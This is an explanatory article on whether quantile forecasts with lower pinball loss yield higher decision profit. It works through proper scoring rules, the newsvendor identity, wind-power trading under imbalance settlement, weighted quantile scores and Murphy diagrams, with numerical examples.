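# Whether a lower pinball loss on quantile forecasts predicts higher decision profit

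## Quantile forecasts, the pinball loss and what profit means here

A quantile forecast is a value that an uncertain quantity is predicted to stay below with a stated probability. Electricity traders, retailers and weather services use such forecasts because a single best guess does not show how far the outcome may differ from it. The standard score for a quantile forecast is the pinball loss, a penalty that grows with the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Researchers and competition organisers commonly rank forecasts by this score. Whether the top-ranked forecast also earns the most money when someone acts on it is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on how one interprets the question.

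For example, a forecaster might predict the next day's output for a wind farm that can produce at most 200 megawatt-hours (MWh) in an hour. For one hour, the forecast is 20 MWh at level 0.1, 100 MWh at level 0.5 and 180 MWh at level 0.9. The level, usually written τ (tau), is the stated probability that output will be below the given value. The forecaster sees a 10% chance of output below 20 MWh, a 50% chance below 100 MWh (the median) and a 90% chance below 180 MWh. The interval from 20 to 180 MWh should contain the output in eight such hours out of ten.

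### The pinball loss

For a forecast q at level τ and an outcome y, the formula, as Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, write it, has two branches:

- τ × (y − q), if the outcome is at or above the forecast;
- (1 − τ) × (q − y), if the outcome is below it.

If the farm produces 190 MWh, the 0.9 forecast of 180 MWh was 10 MWh too low and the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the farm produces 150 MWh, the forecast was 30 MWh too high and the loss is only 0.1 × 30 = 3. Each MWh that the forecast is too low adds nine times as much loss as each MWh that it is too high. This encourages a high forecast, but not an extremely high one, because that would incur the smaller penalty in almost every hour. At level 0.5 both weights are equal and the loss is half the absolute error.

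The two pressures balance exactly at the true quantile, and a short derivation shows why. Let F(q) be the probability that the outcome falls below q, and raise q by a tiny step. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome lies above, and the loss falls by τ per unit of the step. With probability F(q) it lies below, and the loss rises by 1 − τ per unit. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

(1 − τ) × F(q) − τ × (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

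While F(q) is smaller than τ the slope is negative and a higher forecast lowers the expected loss. Once F(q) exceeds τ the slope is positive. The minimum sits where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the quantile at level τ. (If F stays equal to τ over a whole stretch of values, every value in that stretch does equally well.)

Suppose every output between 0 and 200 MWh is equally likely, which makes the three forecasts above exactly right. The expected loss at level 0.9 is then 9.0 for the correct value of 180, 9.25 for a forecast of 170 or 190, and 10.0 for 160 or 200. Even a perfect forecast has an expected loss above zero, because the wind remains uncertain. The expected loss rises slowly near the correct value, and a miss of 20 MWh adds four times as much as a miss of 10.

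Ehm and colleagues call a score consistent for a quantile if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports that quantile. Many scores have this property, and the pinball loss is the best known. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) point out in *Forecasting* that squared error is lowest at the mean and absolute error at the median. Someone who wants a 0.9 quantile but scores forecasts by squared error will therefore favour a forecast of the mean instead.

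### From one level to the whole distribution

The average pinball score combines the losses at several quantile levels into one number by taking their mean over the levels and over many periods. In the example, an output of 150 MWh gives losses of 13 at level 0.1, 25 at level 0.5 and 3 at level 0.9, which average 13.7. *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025), an account of a British competition, averages over nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and over every half-hour. *Tyan-WP* (2026), which presents a forecasting model for wind power, also averages over forecasts made different lengths of time ahead.

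Twice the average pinball loss over all levels between 0 and 1 equals the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS is usually defined by taking the difference, at each possible value, between the predicted probability of an outcome at or below that value and 0 if the value is below the actual outcome or 1 otherwise, then integrating the squared differences over all values. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves that the two are equal; the key step is a change of variable from levels to the values they correspond to. The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, here MWh.

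In practice people approximate the integral on a grid of levels, and the choice of grid affects the result somewhat. For the equally-likely forecast and an output of 150 MWh, the exact CRPS is 29.2. Doubling the average loss over the 99 percentiles, a grid that *CRPS Learning* (2021) describes as a popular choice, gives 29.5. Doubling the average over nine levels gives 32.2, because the nine omit the outermost levels, where the losses in this example shrink towards zero. The remedy in *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023) is to set the loss to zero at levels 0 and 1, join the points with straight lines and take the area underneath. Doubling that area gives 29.0.

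*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) notes that leaving out the spacing term is harmless when the levels are evenly spaced, because a constant factor cannot change a ranking. But the choice of levels can change it. A forecaster with very poor 0.99 quantiles can rank first when only levels from 0.1 to 0.9 are scored.

These scores belong to the theory of proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the theory with scores as rewards, so higher is better, but most later work treats them as penalties, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The pinball loss at one level is proper but not strictly proper for the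 whole distribution, because two distributions with the same 0.9 quantile get the same score at level 0.9 however much they differ elsewhere. The CRPS is strictly proper for all distributions with a finite mean.

Gneiting and Raftery also show that a score without this property can favor overconfident forecasts. They took 16,015 records of 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure over the North American Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000. Each record held five runs of a weather model, and the runs agreed too closely, with a typical error 1.55 times their typical spread. They turned each set of runs into a bell-shaped distribution, multiplied its spread by a factor r, and looked for the r with the best average score. Under four proper scores, the best r was between 1.62 (the CRPS) and 2.41, which correctly widens the forecasts. Under two improper scores with some intuitive appeal,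 the best r was 0.05 and 0.02, so selecting forecasts by those scores would have left an already overconfident system with almost no spread.

The pinball loss avoids that failure. But properness concerns the forecaster's incentive to report honestly. It does not determine which of two imperfect forecasts serves a user better, and all real forecasts are imperfect to some degree.

### Calibration and sharpness

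A quantile forecast is calibrated if outcomes fall below it at the rate given by its level. For example, output should be below the 0.9 quantile forecast in about 90 out of 100 hours. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* treats calibration as necessary for a forecast to be meaningful, though calibration is far from sufficient.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) illustrated this with a simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a number representing the current state of the weather, then an outcome scattered around that number with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew the state and issued the correct distribution, while a "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution, which had variance 2. Both appeared calibrated in the usual graphical check, as did two other forecasters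 whose predictions contained deliberate errors.

The ideal forecaster differs from the climatological one in sharpness, the concentration of the predicted distribution. The expected pinball loss reflects this difference. At level 0.9, it is about 0.18 for the ideal forecaster and 0.25 for the climatological one. Gneiting and colleagues summarize their advice as "the sharper the better, subject to calibration".

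Adding the pinball losses at levels 0.1 and 0.9 shows how the loss combines the two qualities. The sum equals one tenth of the width of the interval between the two forecasts, plus the distance by which the outcome misses the interval, if it does. For the interval from 20 to 180 MWh, the width contributes 16. An output of 150 MWh adds nothing, while an output of 190 MWh adds 10. Narrowing the interval reduces the width term but risks more misses. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a work on financial portfolios, uses this kind of sum under the name interval score.

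The pinball loss combines calibration and sharpness in a single number, so a forecaster can sometimes lower it by accepting a little miscalibration in exchange for sharpness, a trade-off that Browell and colleagues mention. Of two forecasts with equal losses, one may be too wide and the other wrong too often. That difference might well matter to a trader who acts on the 0.9 quantile alone.

### Selling electricity before producing it

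Much of the evidence on forecasts and money comes from electricity markets, where a wind farm sells its output before anyone knows how much it will produce. The main sale takes place in the day-ahead auction. Nord Pool's *Day-ahead market* describes an exchange where buyers and sellers submit closed bids until noon Central European Time for delivery the next day. An algorithm then sets one price, the day-ahead price, for each period and zone where supply and demand meet, within the limits of the grid. The periods used to be hours, but EPEX SPOT (2025), another exchange, reports that the coupled European auctions switched to quarter-hours for delivery from 1 October 2025. Its British and Swiss markets did not switch.

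A wind farm rarely produces exactly the amount it sold, and imbalance settlement deals with the difference. In Britain, according to Elexon's *Imbalance Pricing*, the settlement system compares each company's contracted volume with its metered volume for every half-hour. Britain uses a single imbalance price, which companies receive for a surplus and pay for a deficit. Under dual pricing, surpluses and deficits settle at different prices. According to ACER, the agency of the European Union's energy regulators, dual pricing gives each company a reason to keep its own position in balance, while a single price gives it a reason to help the system as a whole. Three countries still apply dual pricing, according to Compass Lexecon's *Assessment of the Imbalance Settlement Harmonisation Methodology* (2026). The price spread is the imbalance price minus the day-ahead price, and it can be positive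 or negative.

### Profit, regret and the decision rule

Decision profit is the money somebody earns by acting on a forecast under a stated decision rule. Regret is the profit lost compared with the best action in hindsight. Suppose the wind farm sells an amount s at the day-ahead price D, produces y, and settles the difference at a single imbalance price B. Leaving aside running costs, which do not depend on the sale, its profit is

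D × s + B × (y − s).

Suppose the day-ahead price is £60 per MWh and the farm produces 150 MWh. The farm may sell anything from 0 to 200 MWh, and its sales do not affect the prices. One rule is to sell the amount given by the 0.5 quantile forecast, and another is to sell the amount given by the 0.9 quantile forecast.

| Amount sold | Profit if the imbalance price is £40 | Profit if the imbalance price is £80 |
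|---|---|---|
| 100 MWh (the 0.5 forecast) | £8,000 | £10,000 |
| 180 MWh (the 0.9 forecast) | £9,600 | £8,400 |
| Best amount in hindsight | £10,000 (selling 200 MWh) | £12,000 (selling nothing) |

At the lower imbalance price, selling the 0.9 forecast leaves a regret of £400, compared with £2,000 for selling the median. At the higher price the regrets are £3,600 and £2,000, so selling the median does better. The wind forecast, the output and therefore every pinball loss are the same at both prices. Profit depends on the decision rule and the prices as well as the forecast. In this stylised market the best sale in hindsight depends only on the sign of the price spread, so a trader might gain more from a better price forecast than from a better wind forecast.

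Regret is zero when the decision is exactly right, just as pinball loss is zero when the forecast is exactly right. In some decisions, such as how much perishable stock to order, the two are equal up to a constant factor, but in the market above they are not.

### Three readings of the question

Browell and colleagues write that a forecast "only has value if it leads to better decisions". Petropoulos and colleagues follow the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who in 1993 distinguished a forecast's quality from its value. They want theory that establishes when one forecast is fundamentally better than another for a whole class of decisions. At least three different claims can be made about how quality relates to value.

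The narrowest version of the question is whether, under a fixed decision rule and pay-off, the forecast with the lower expected pinball loss of two also brings the higher expected profit. This is a mathematical question, which a proof or a counterexample can settle once the pay-off is specified.

A company with ten candidate models usually wants to know whether ranking them by average pinball loss puts them in the same order as ranking them by profit. The two rankings can differ even where a lower loss raises expected profit in each single decision, because the average may cover nine or 99 quantile levels while the trading rule uses two of them, and because a few hours of extreme prices can determine a whole year's profit. The rankings can also agree by luck, particularly when there are few models.

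Even when pinball loss and profit rank models in the same order, the profit gap between the best and the worst model can be too small to cover the cost of the better one. In the wind example, moving the 0.9 forecast from 160 to the correct 180 MWh cuts the expected pinball loss at that level by a tenth, from 10 to 9. The correction is worth £50 an hour on average to a user whose regret is £50 for each unit of that loss, but nothing to a trader who sets the sale purely by the expected sign of the price spread.

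## Theory: decisions whose cost is the pinball loss

In the newsvendor problem, a newspaper seller buys copies in the morning, cannot get more during the day and keeps whatever does not sell. The pinball loss of an order equals its regret up to a constant factor, so the order with the lower loss always earns more. A wind farm that sells its output a day ahead faces the same problem in some markets.

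### The newsvendor identity

Suppose a shop buys a product for £4 a unit, sells it for £10 and gets £2 back for each leftover. If it orders one unit too few, it misses a margin of £6, the underage cost (cu). If it orders one unit too many, it loses £2, the overage cost (co). Write x for the order and y for the demand. The profit has two cases:

- If demand is at least as large as the order, the shop sells x units and earns cu × x, which is the same as cu × y − cu × (y − x).
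- If demand is smaller, the shop sells y units and loses co on each leftover, so it earns cu × y − co × (x − y).

Either way, the profit is cu × y minus a penalty proportional to the miss, at a rate of cu for a shortage and co for a surplus. The pinball loss has the same shape, with rates τ and 1 − τ. Setting τ to cu/(cu + co) and multiplying the loss by cu + co makes both rates match, which gives

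profit = cu × demand − (cu + co) × (pinball loss of the order at level cu/(cu + co)).

This level is the decision's critical level, here 6/8 = 0.75. If demand is 100 units, an order of 120 has a pinball loss of 0.25 × 20 = 5 and earns 600 − 8 × 5 = £560. An order of 90 has a pinball loss of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 and earns 600 − 8 × 7.5 = £540. Subtracting costs from revenue gives the same profits. The order of 120 brings in £1,000 from customers and £40 from leftovers and costs £480, while the order of 90 brings in £900 and costs £360.

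The first term, cu × demand, is the profit from an order that matches demand exactly, and no forecast can change it. The second term is the regret. The identity holds for every outcome, so it does not depend on calibration or on the forecaster knowing the true distribution. A shop that tests ten models on last year's demand, with constant costs, will rank them the same way by profit as by pinball loss at level 0.75. The ranking may differ on next year's demand, but it will still be the same for both measures.

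However, the loss has to be calculated at the right level. At level 0.5, the order of 120 has a loss of 10 and the order of 90 has a loss of 5, so the order with the lower loss earned £20 less. The shop also has to order the quantity being scored. If it orders the median forecast instead, improving its 0.75 forecast adds no profit.

Costs of this kind are very common in operations management, according to Bruzda (2016), and the best order is then a quantile forecast of demand. The critical level can be hard to work out because it depends on more than the margin. If each disappointed customer also costs the shop £3 in goodwill, the underage cost rises to £9 and the critical level to 9/11, or about 0.82. The first term of the identity remains £6 times demand, because goodwill is not part of the margin. *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* (2021) allows companies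 to set the level by rule of thumb when they do not know the distribution of demand. This is practical, but a lower pinball loss at a level chosen this way no longer guarantees a higher profit.

A shop that sells out does not know how much more it could have sold. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026) analyses a substitute for the pinball loss that uses only past sales and orders. In one example, demand and past orders follow normal distributions with means 10 and 11, both with standard deviation 1, and the critical level is 0.75. The slope of the expected substitute loss equals the slope of the expected pinball loss times the probability that a past order exceeded the quantity being evaluated. Both expected losses are therefore lowest at the same order, 10.67.

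The substitute loss and the true pinball loss are both lowest at the best order, but they can rank other orders differently. Few past orders were large enough to reveal that an order is excessive, so the substitute penalises excessive orders lightly. Adding up the slopes puts the substitute loss 0.06 above its minimum for an order of 12 and 0.11 above it for an order of 9.8. On the true pinball loss, and therefore in money, the order of 12 is worse, at 0.19 above the minimum against 0.14 for the order of 9.8.

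### Selling wind power under two-price settlement

Under two-price settlement, which is another name for dual pricing, a wind farm that produces more than it sold gets less than the day-ahead price for the surplus, and one that produces less pays more than the day-ahead price for the shortfall. Suppose the day-ahead price is £60 per MWh, a surplus earns £50 and a shortfall costs £90. The surplus penalty is then £10 and the shortfall penalty £30. Selling one MWh too little costs the farm £10, so this is the underage cost, and selling one too much costs £30. The critical level is 10/(10 + 30) = 0.25, and

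profit = 60 × output − 40 × (pinball loss of the amount sold at level 0.25).

If every output from 0 to 200 MWh is equally likely, the 0.25 quantile is 50 MWh. A farm that sells 50 MWh has an expected imbalance cost of £750 an hour, while one that sells the median, 100 MWh, has an expected cost of £1,000. Selling 50 MWh costs less even though the farm will produce more than that three times out of four, because each MWh of shortfall costs more than each MWh of surplus. This reasoning fails under a single imbalance price, because an imbalance can then earn money as well as lose it.

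Wind forecasters recognised the connection early. Bremnes (2004), in *Probabilistic wind power forecasts using local quantile regression*, noted that for some purposes optimal economic decisions require quantiles, and applied the method to a Norwegian wind farm. Giebel and Denhard (2017), in *Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting*, report that the method raised revenue from about 75–79% of the ideal income to about 79–86%, depending on the forecast horizon. The baseline was forecasts taken directly from a weather model, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of having quantiles at all. Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis (2007), in *Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power*, argued that accurate single-value forecasts reduce penalties, but predictive distributions allow strategies that increase revenue further.

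In a real market the trader does not know the penalties when bidding. *Trading wind energy on the basis of probabilistic forecasts* (Zugno, Jónsson and Pinson, 2013) studies Nord Pool under rules that penalised only producers with a surplus in hours when the whole system had a surplus, and only producers with a shortfall in hours when it had a deficit. The paper proves that the trader can replace the unknown penalties with their expected values and then proceed as before. For example, a 40% chance of a £25 surplus penalty has an expected value of £10, and a 50% chance of a £60 shortfall penalty has an expected value of £30, so the critical level is again 0.25.

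The proof assumes that the farm is too small to influence prices, that its operator cares only about expected revenue, and that the penalties are independent of the farm's output. The last assumption is questionable in a small power system, where a windy day may raise the farm's output and also push the whole system into surplus. Zugno and his co-authors acknowledge this and leave it to future research.

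Uncertain penalties also weaken the link between loss and profit, which now holds on average rather than in every hour. In hindsight, the best level was 1 for an hour in which only surpluses were penalized and 0 for an hour in which only shortfalls were. The forecast with the lower loss at level 0.25 can therefore earn less in any given hour, and many hours may pass before its expected advantage appears in realized profit.

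The same researchers tested the strategy on data from eastern Denmark for March to December 2008. They simulated one producer that always sold the mean forecast and another that sold the quantile at the critical level, which they forecast separately for each hour. The second producer's imbalance costs were 11% lower, at €3,623 per megawatt of capacity instead of €4,077, but its total revenue was only about 0.5% higher because imbalance costs were small relative to revenue. Even this gain may be somewhat optimistic, because the forecasts of which direction of imbalance would be penalized used information from one hour before delivery, when real bids would have closed the day before.

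Zugno and colleagues found that the theoretically optimal bids did worse than bids kept close to the mean forecast. When they kept each bid within 10% of the mean forecast, imbalance costs fell by about 15%, and with a limit of 20% they fell by almost 25%. Without a limit, the producer often sold close to nothing or close to full capacity, because the forecasts gave a high probability to one direction of the penalty. When the penalty went the other way, a single hour could be very expensive. The researchers attribute the result to errors in the probabilistic forecasts. All these strategies used the same wind forecast, so the pinball losses of its quantiles were identical, and the differences in revenue came entirely from how the producer used the forecast.

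### Smaller gains near the optimum

The identity gives the profit from a better forecast, and a short calculation shows that this profit shrinks quickly as the forecast approaches the true quantile. The slope of the expected pinball loss at a forecast x is F(x) − τ, as in the earlier derivation, so it is zero at the true quantile q. Close to q, it is approximately f(q) × (x − q), where f is the probability density of the outcome. Adding up the slope from q to x gives

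expected excess loss ≈ f(q) × (x − q)² / 2.

Multiplying by cu + co converts this to money. For the wind farm, the density is 1/200 everywhere, so the formula is exact. If the 0.25 forecast is wrong by 20 MWh, the farm loses an extra £40 an hour on average. An error of 10 MWh costs £10, and an error of 5 MWh costs £2.50. Reducing the error from 20 to 10 saves £30 an hour, and reducing it from 10 to 5 saves £7.50, or about 0.14% of the farm's average revenue of £5,250. For other distributions, the formula is approximate. In the normal example above, ordering 10 instead of 10.67 adds 0.081 to the expected loss, while the formula gives 0.072.

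The same cost curve applies when a trader misjudges the critical level. If the correct level is 0.25, using the median costs the farm an extra £250 an hour and using level 0.75 costs an extra £1,000, so doubling the error in the level quadruples the cost. Limits on the bids probably helped so much in Denmark because they reduced the largest errors, which were by far the most expensive.

New information can also improve a forecast, and its returns do not diminish in the same way. Even if the farm always sells the exact 0.25 quantile, it still pays £750 an hour on average, because its output remains uncertain. If better weather information halved the range of possible outputs in each hour, from 200 MWh to 100 MWh, the expected cost would also halve, to £375. A company that already has well-calibrated quantiles will usually gain more from new information than from adjusting those quantiles further.

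### Averaging over levels

The results so far concern the loss at one quantile level, but published comparisons usually average it over many levels, and a lower average does not always mean higher profit. Suppose a company with an underage cost of 9 and an overage cost of 1 acts on the 0.9 quantile, and two forecasts have the following average losses.

| | Loss at 0.1 | Loss at 0.5 | Loss at 0.9 | Average loss | Cost to the company |
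|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 20 |
| Forecast B | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 23 |

Forecast B has the lower average pinball loss, but using it would cost the company 15% more. B is better only at the median, which the company never uses.

The average corresponds to a decision problem for a group of users. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) derives the pinball loss from a decision where a unit of some resource costs C and a unit of unmet need costs L, so the best quantile level is 1 − C/L. Averaging the loss over a range of users with different values of C and L gives the CRPS. In the table, three companies with critical levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, each with cu + co equal to 10, would pay 90 in total with forecast A and 87 with forecast B. A public weather service with many different users might reasonably choose B,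 but the plain average assumes that users at every level have equal sums at stake.

Extreme levels also have little influence on the average, and *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (2021) describes this as a drawback of the score. If the outcome is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a perfect forecast has an expected loss of 0.40 at the median and 0.027 at level 0.99. Cutting the loss at the median by 10% therefore lowers the average more than eliminating the loss at level 0.99 would. Yet 0.99 is the critical level for a hospital or grid operator for whom a shortage costs 99 times as much as a surplus.

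Scoring forecasts only at the critical level is correct in expectation, but a finite record may contain too little information. In 100 hours, only about one outcome will exceed a well-calibrated 0.99 forecast, and the score depends heavily on that hour. According to the net-load study, this makes scores for individual tail quantiles too variable to distinguish between forecasting systems. For a battery that trades on price forecasts, Serafin and Uniejewski (2024), in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, found that choosing models by their loss at the traded levels earned no more than choosing them by their average loss over all 99 percentiles. A company with a short record might do better to average the loss over several levels near its critical level, which is less noisy but matches its decision less closely.

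### Stakes that change from period to period

The link can also fail when a company always acts on the same level. Suppose cu + co is 10 in one period and 100 in the next, with the critical level unchanged. Forecast A has losses of 1 and 3, and forecast B has losses of 3 and 2. A has the lower average loss, 2 against 2.5. But A costs 10 × 1 + 100 × 3 = 310 and B costs 10 × 3 + 100 × 2 = 230, because A's larger loss came in the period when cu + co was 100.

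The average difference in cost between two forecasts equals the average stake times the average difference in loss, plus the covariance between the stake and the difference in loss. In the example, the average stake is 55 and A's average loss is 0.5 lower, so the first term makes A cheaper by 27.5 per period. The covariance adds 67.5 to A's cost, so A costs 40 more per period overall. If the stakes are unrelated to which forecast does better, the covariance is close to zero over a long record, and the forecasts can safely be compared by their plain average loss.

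In electricity markets that seems unlikely. Penalties are high when the system as a whole is short of power, which can happen because many wind forecasts were too high at the same time. A model that does well on ordinary days but poorly in such hours could have an excellent average score and still cost its user a lot of money. The critical level also moves with the penalties. On one example day in the Danish study, the strategy sold nearly full capacity in the first hours and almost nothing in the last. The relevant score for such a trader is the loss at each hour's critical level, weighted by that hour's cu + co and summed over all hours. If the penalties are known, this sum is the regret. Calculating it requires the history of penalties, which a forecasting competition that scores only wind output would not normally use.

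### Scores that match a business's payoffs

If the plain average gives the wrong weights, a company can choose better ones. *Evaluating Quantile Assessments* (Jose and Winkler, 2009) shows that scoring rules designed for probabilities give forecasters the wrong incentives when they report quantiles. It then studies a linear family of proper scores for one or several quantiles and relates them to a realistic decision problem. A less dispersed distribution earns a better expected score, which is consistent with the wind farm example, where costs fell by half when uncertainty did.

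*Quantile Evaluation, Sensitivity to Bracketing, and Sharing Business Payoffs* (Grushka-Cockayne, Lichtendahl and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to a general rule that adds up one weighted component for each quantile. It shows how to set the weights so that the score matches the payoffs in many business settings. In the simplest case, the weight comes from the newsvendor identity and is cu + co for the decision that uses the quantile.

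Suppose a company makes one decision with underage and overage costs of 9 and 1, and another where both costs are 1. The first decision uses the 0.9 quantile, whose pinball loss gets a weight of 10, and the second uses the median, whose loss gets a weight of 2. With the losses from the table of forecasts A and B, A costs 10 × 2.0 + 2 × 5.0 = 30 and B costs 10 × 2.3 + 2 × 4.0 = 31. The unweighted average of the two losses ranks B first instead, at 3.15 against 3.5 for A.

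Such a score can also determine a forecaster's pay. If the shop from the first example pays its forecaster 5% of the profit, the forecaster receives £28 for the order of 120 and £27 for the order of 90. This pay also depends on demand, which the forecaster can't control, so the forecaster can raise the expected payment only by reporting the best available 0.75 quantile. A fixed fee minus 5% of the weighted pinball loss gives the same incentive without exposing the forecaster to a bad sales year.

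Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues also considered how to score forecasts that a company combines. They propose that the combined quantile should score better than that of a randomly chosen forecaster only if the forecasts bracket the outcome, meaning that at least one is too high and at least one too low. The pinball loss has this property for simple averages. With demand at 100, forecasts of 90 and 120 have an average loss of 6.25 at level 0.75, while their midpoint, 105, has a loss of 1.25. The shop earns £590 by ordering the midpoint, compared with an average of £550 from the two separate orders. If the forecasts are 110 and 120, both too high, their average loss is 3.75, the same as the loss of their midpoint. Squared error would still favour the midpoint, even though ordering it would earn the shop no more than the two separate orders do on average.

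Weights cannot correct every mismatch between the pinball loss and a decision's cost. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* reviews the result that a quantile is the best action only if the cost is generalised piecewise linear. In the form Ehm and colleagues give, the cost is τ × (g(y) − g(x)) when the outcome y is at or above the forecast x, and (1 − τ) × (g(x) − g(y)) when it is below, where g is any function that never decreases. The pinball loss is the case g(t) = t, in which a unit of error in a given direction adds the same cost wherever it occurs.

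Suppose instead that underage and overage costs are both £5 for each of the first 100 units and both £2.50 for each unit after that, perhaps because of quantity discounts. The critical level is still 0.5. If demand is 100, an order of 80 has a pinball loss of 10 and loses £100 of profit, while an order of 130 has a pinball loss of 15 but loses only £75. The forecast with the higher pinball loss therefore earns £25 more, even though the company scores its forecasts at the correct level and there is only one period, so no averaging is involved.

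## Theory: why one score cannot rank forecasts for every decision

Ehm and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, every score that is consistent for a quantile is a weighted sum of elementary scores. Each elementary score measures the regret of a yes-or-no decision at one threshold. The pinball loss weights all thresholds equally, so a user with most at stake in one part of the range can earn more from the forecast with the higher pinball loss, as happened in the discount example.

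### Elementary scores

Suppose an action pays only if the outcome y exceeds a threshold θ (theta), and someone takes it whenever a quantile forecast x is above θ. For a quantile at level τ, the elementary score at θ is

- τ, if x is at or below θ but y is above it (a missed opportunity);
- 1 − τ, if x is above θ but y is at or below it (a mistaken action);
- 0, if both lie on the same side of θ.

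Ehm and colleagues illustrate this with a bettor called Quinn, who can stake money on the outcome exceeding θ. Say the stake is £10 and a winning bet pays out £100, for a net gain of £90. If F(θ) is the probability that the outcome does not exceed θ, the expected profit from betting is

90 × (1 − F(θ)) − 10 × F(θ) = 90 − 100 × F(θ).

This is positive when F(θ) is below 0.9, which means Quinn's 0.9 quantile lies above θ. The right quantile level is always the net gain divided by the payout.

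A bettor who knew the outcome in advance would bet only on winners. Compared with that bettor, Quinn's regret is £90 for a missed win and £10 for a lost bet. This regret equals £100 times the elementary score at level 0.9. The size of the forecast error makes no difference. If θ is 50 and the outcome is 49, forecasts of 51 and 500 both lose Quinn £10.

Adding up the elementary scores over all thresholds gives the pinball loss. For a 0.9 forecast of 180 MWh and an output of 150 MWh, each threshold from 150 up to 180 contributes 0.1, so the total is 0.1 × 30 = 3, as before. Other consistent scores add up the same elementary scores with different weights. The function g from the cost formula above is the running total of those weights. In the discount example, g rises by £10 per unit up to 100 and by £5 per unit after that.

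This also explains why the pinball loss suits the newsvendor. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2018) treats a continuous decision as a series of yes-or-no decisions, one for each further unit. A shop that stocks a 101st unit, for example, will sell it only if demand exceeds 100. With constant costs, the stakes are the same for every unit, so the pinball loss's equal weights are correct.

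### A lower loss and a worse decision

Suppose a wind farm produces 10 MWh in one hour and 100 MWh in another, and two models forecast the median. A user bets £10 at even money whenever the forecast is above 12 MWh.

| | Forecast when output is 10 | Forecast when output is 100 | Average pinball loss | Profit from betting above 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 14 | 100 | 1.0 | £0 (one bet lost, one won) |
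| Forecast B | 10 | 110 | 2.5 | £10 (one bet won) |

Forecast A has the lower pinball loss, but the user does better with forecast B. A's error of 4 MWh puts it on the wrong side of the user's 12 MWh threshold. B's error is larger, but it does not change the user's decision because 100 and 110 MWh are both well above the threshold.

B is better for thresholds from 10 up to 14 MWh, A is better from 100 up to 110 MWh, and they do equally well everywhere else. A has the lower pinball loss because it does worse than B over a range of only 4 MWh, while B does worse than A over 10 MWh. A would also earn more in total for a large group of users whose thresholds are spread evenly over the whole range. But for a factory that runs one machine whenever it expects more than 12 MWh, only the 12 MWh threshold matters, so B is better.

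Ben Bouallègue and colleagues note that a large improvement in forecast quality can bring no extra value and a small one can bring a lot. In the example, lowering the forecast of 14 to 13 cuts A's pinball loss by a quarter but changes no decision at threshold 12. Lowering it from 12.1 to 11.9 would barely affect the loss but would save the user a £10 bet. Probabilities can also differ without changing a decision. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) combine reports of 0.3 and 0.8 into one probability. Averaging them gives 0.55 and multiplying the odds gives 0.63, but anyone who acts above 0.5 would act either way.

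### How to read a Murphy diagram

A Murphy diagram plots each forecast's average elementary score against the threshold. Ehm and colleagues named it after Allan Murphy, who drew similar diagrams for probability forecasts in 1977. The forecast with the lower curve at a user's threshold would have served that user better. The height of the curve times the payout is the average regret per decision, and the area under the curve is the average pinball loss.

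In the two-hour example, A's curve has a height of 0.25 from 10 to 14 and is zero elsewhere, so its area is 1.0. B's curve has the same height from 100 to 110 and an area of 2.5. Comparing the pinball losses means comparing only these two areas.

One forecast dominates another if its curve is never above the other's. No user of that quantile level would have done worse with the dominant forecast, whatever their threshold. If the curves cross, some users would have done better with one forecast and some with the other. On a finite record, checking for dominance takes a finite number of steps, because the curves can jump only at values that a forecast or an outcome took.

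Ehm and colleagues drew the Murphy diagram for two-hour-ahead forecasts of the 0.9 quantile of wind speed at the Stateline wind farm in the Pacific Northwest, using 5,136 hours of data from May to November 2003. They compared a model that distinguishes between weather regimes with a simple autoregressive benchmark. Wind speeds stayed below the forecasts 89.7% and 90.9% of the time, so both models were well calibrated, but the regime model's average forecast was lower, at 9.2 metres per second against 9.7. Wind speed cannot fall below zero, so a lower 0.9 quantile means a sharper forecast. The regime model also did better in the Murphy diagram.

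Other comparisons gave no such clear winner. Ehm and colleagues used the version of the diagram for means to compare professional forecasters' predictions of mean US inflation with those from a consumer survey, over 129 quarters from 1982 to 2014. The curves crossed because the professionals did better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, perhaps because the consumers were more accurate during the high inflation before 1992. However, the 95% confidence bands for the difference included zero at every threshold, so the record was too short to establish either advantage. In an artificial data set of ten forecasters who gave probabilities for 21 events, one forecaster dominated the other in only 3 of the 45 pairs.

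Those confidence bands apply to one threshold at a time. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) uses the elementary scores to build a test of whether one forecast outperforms another under all consistent scores at once.

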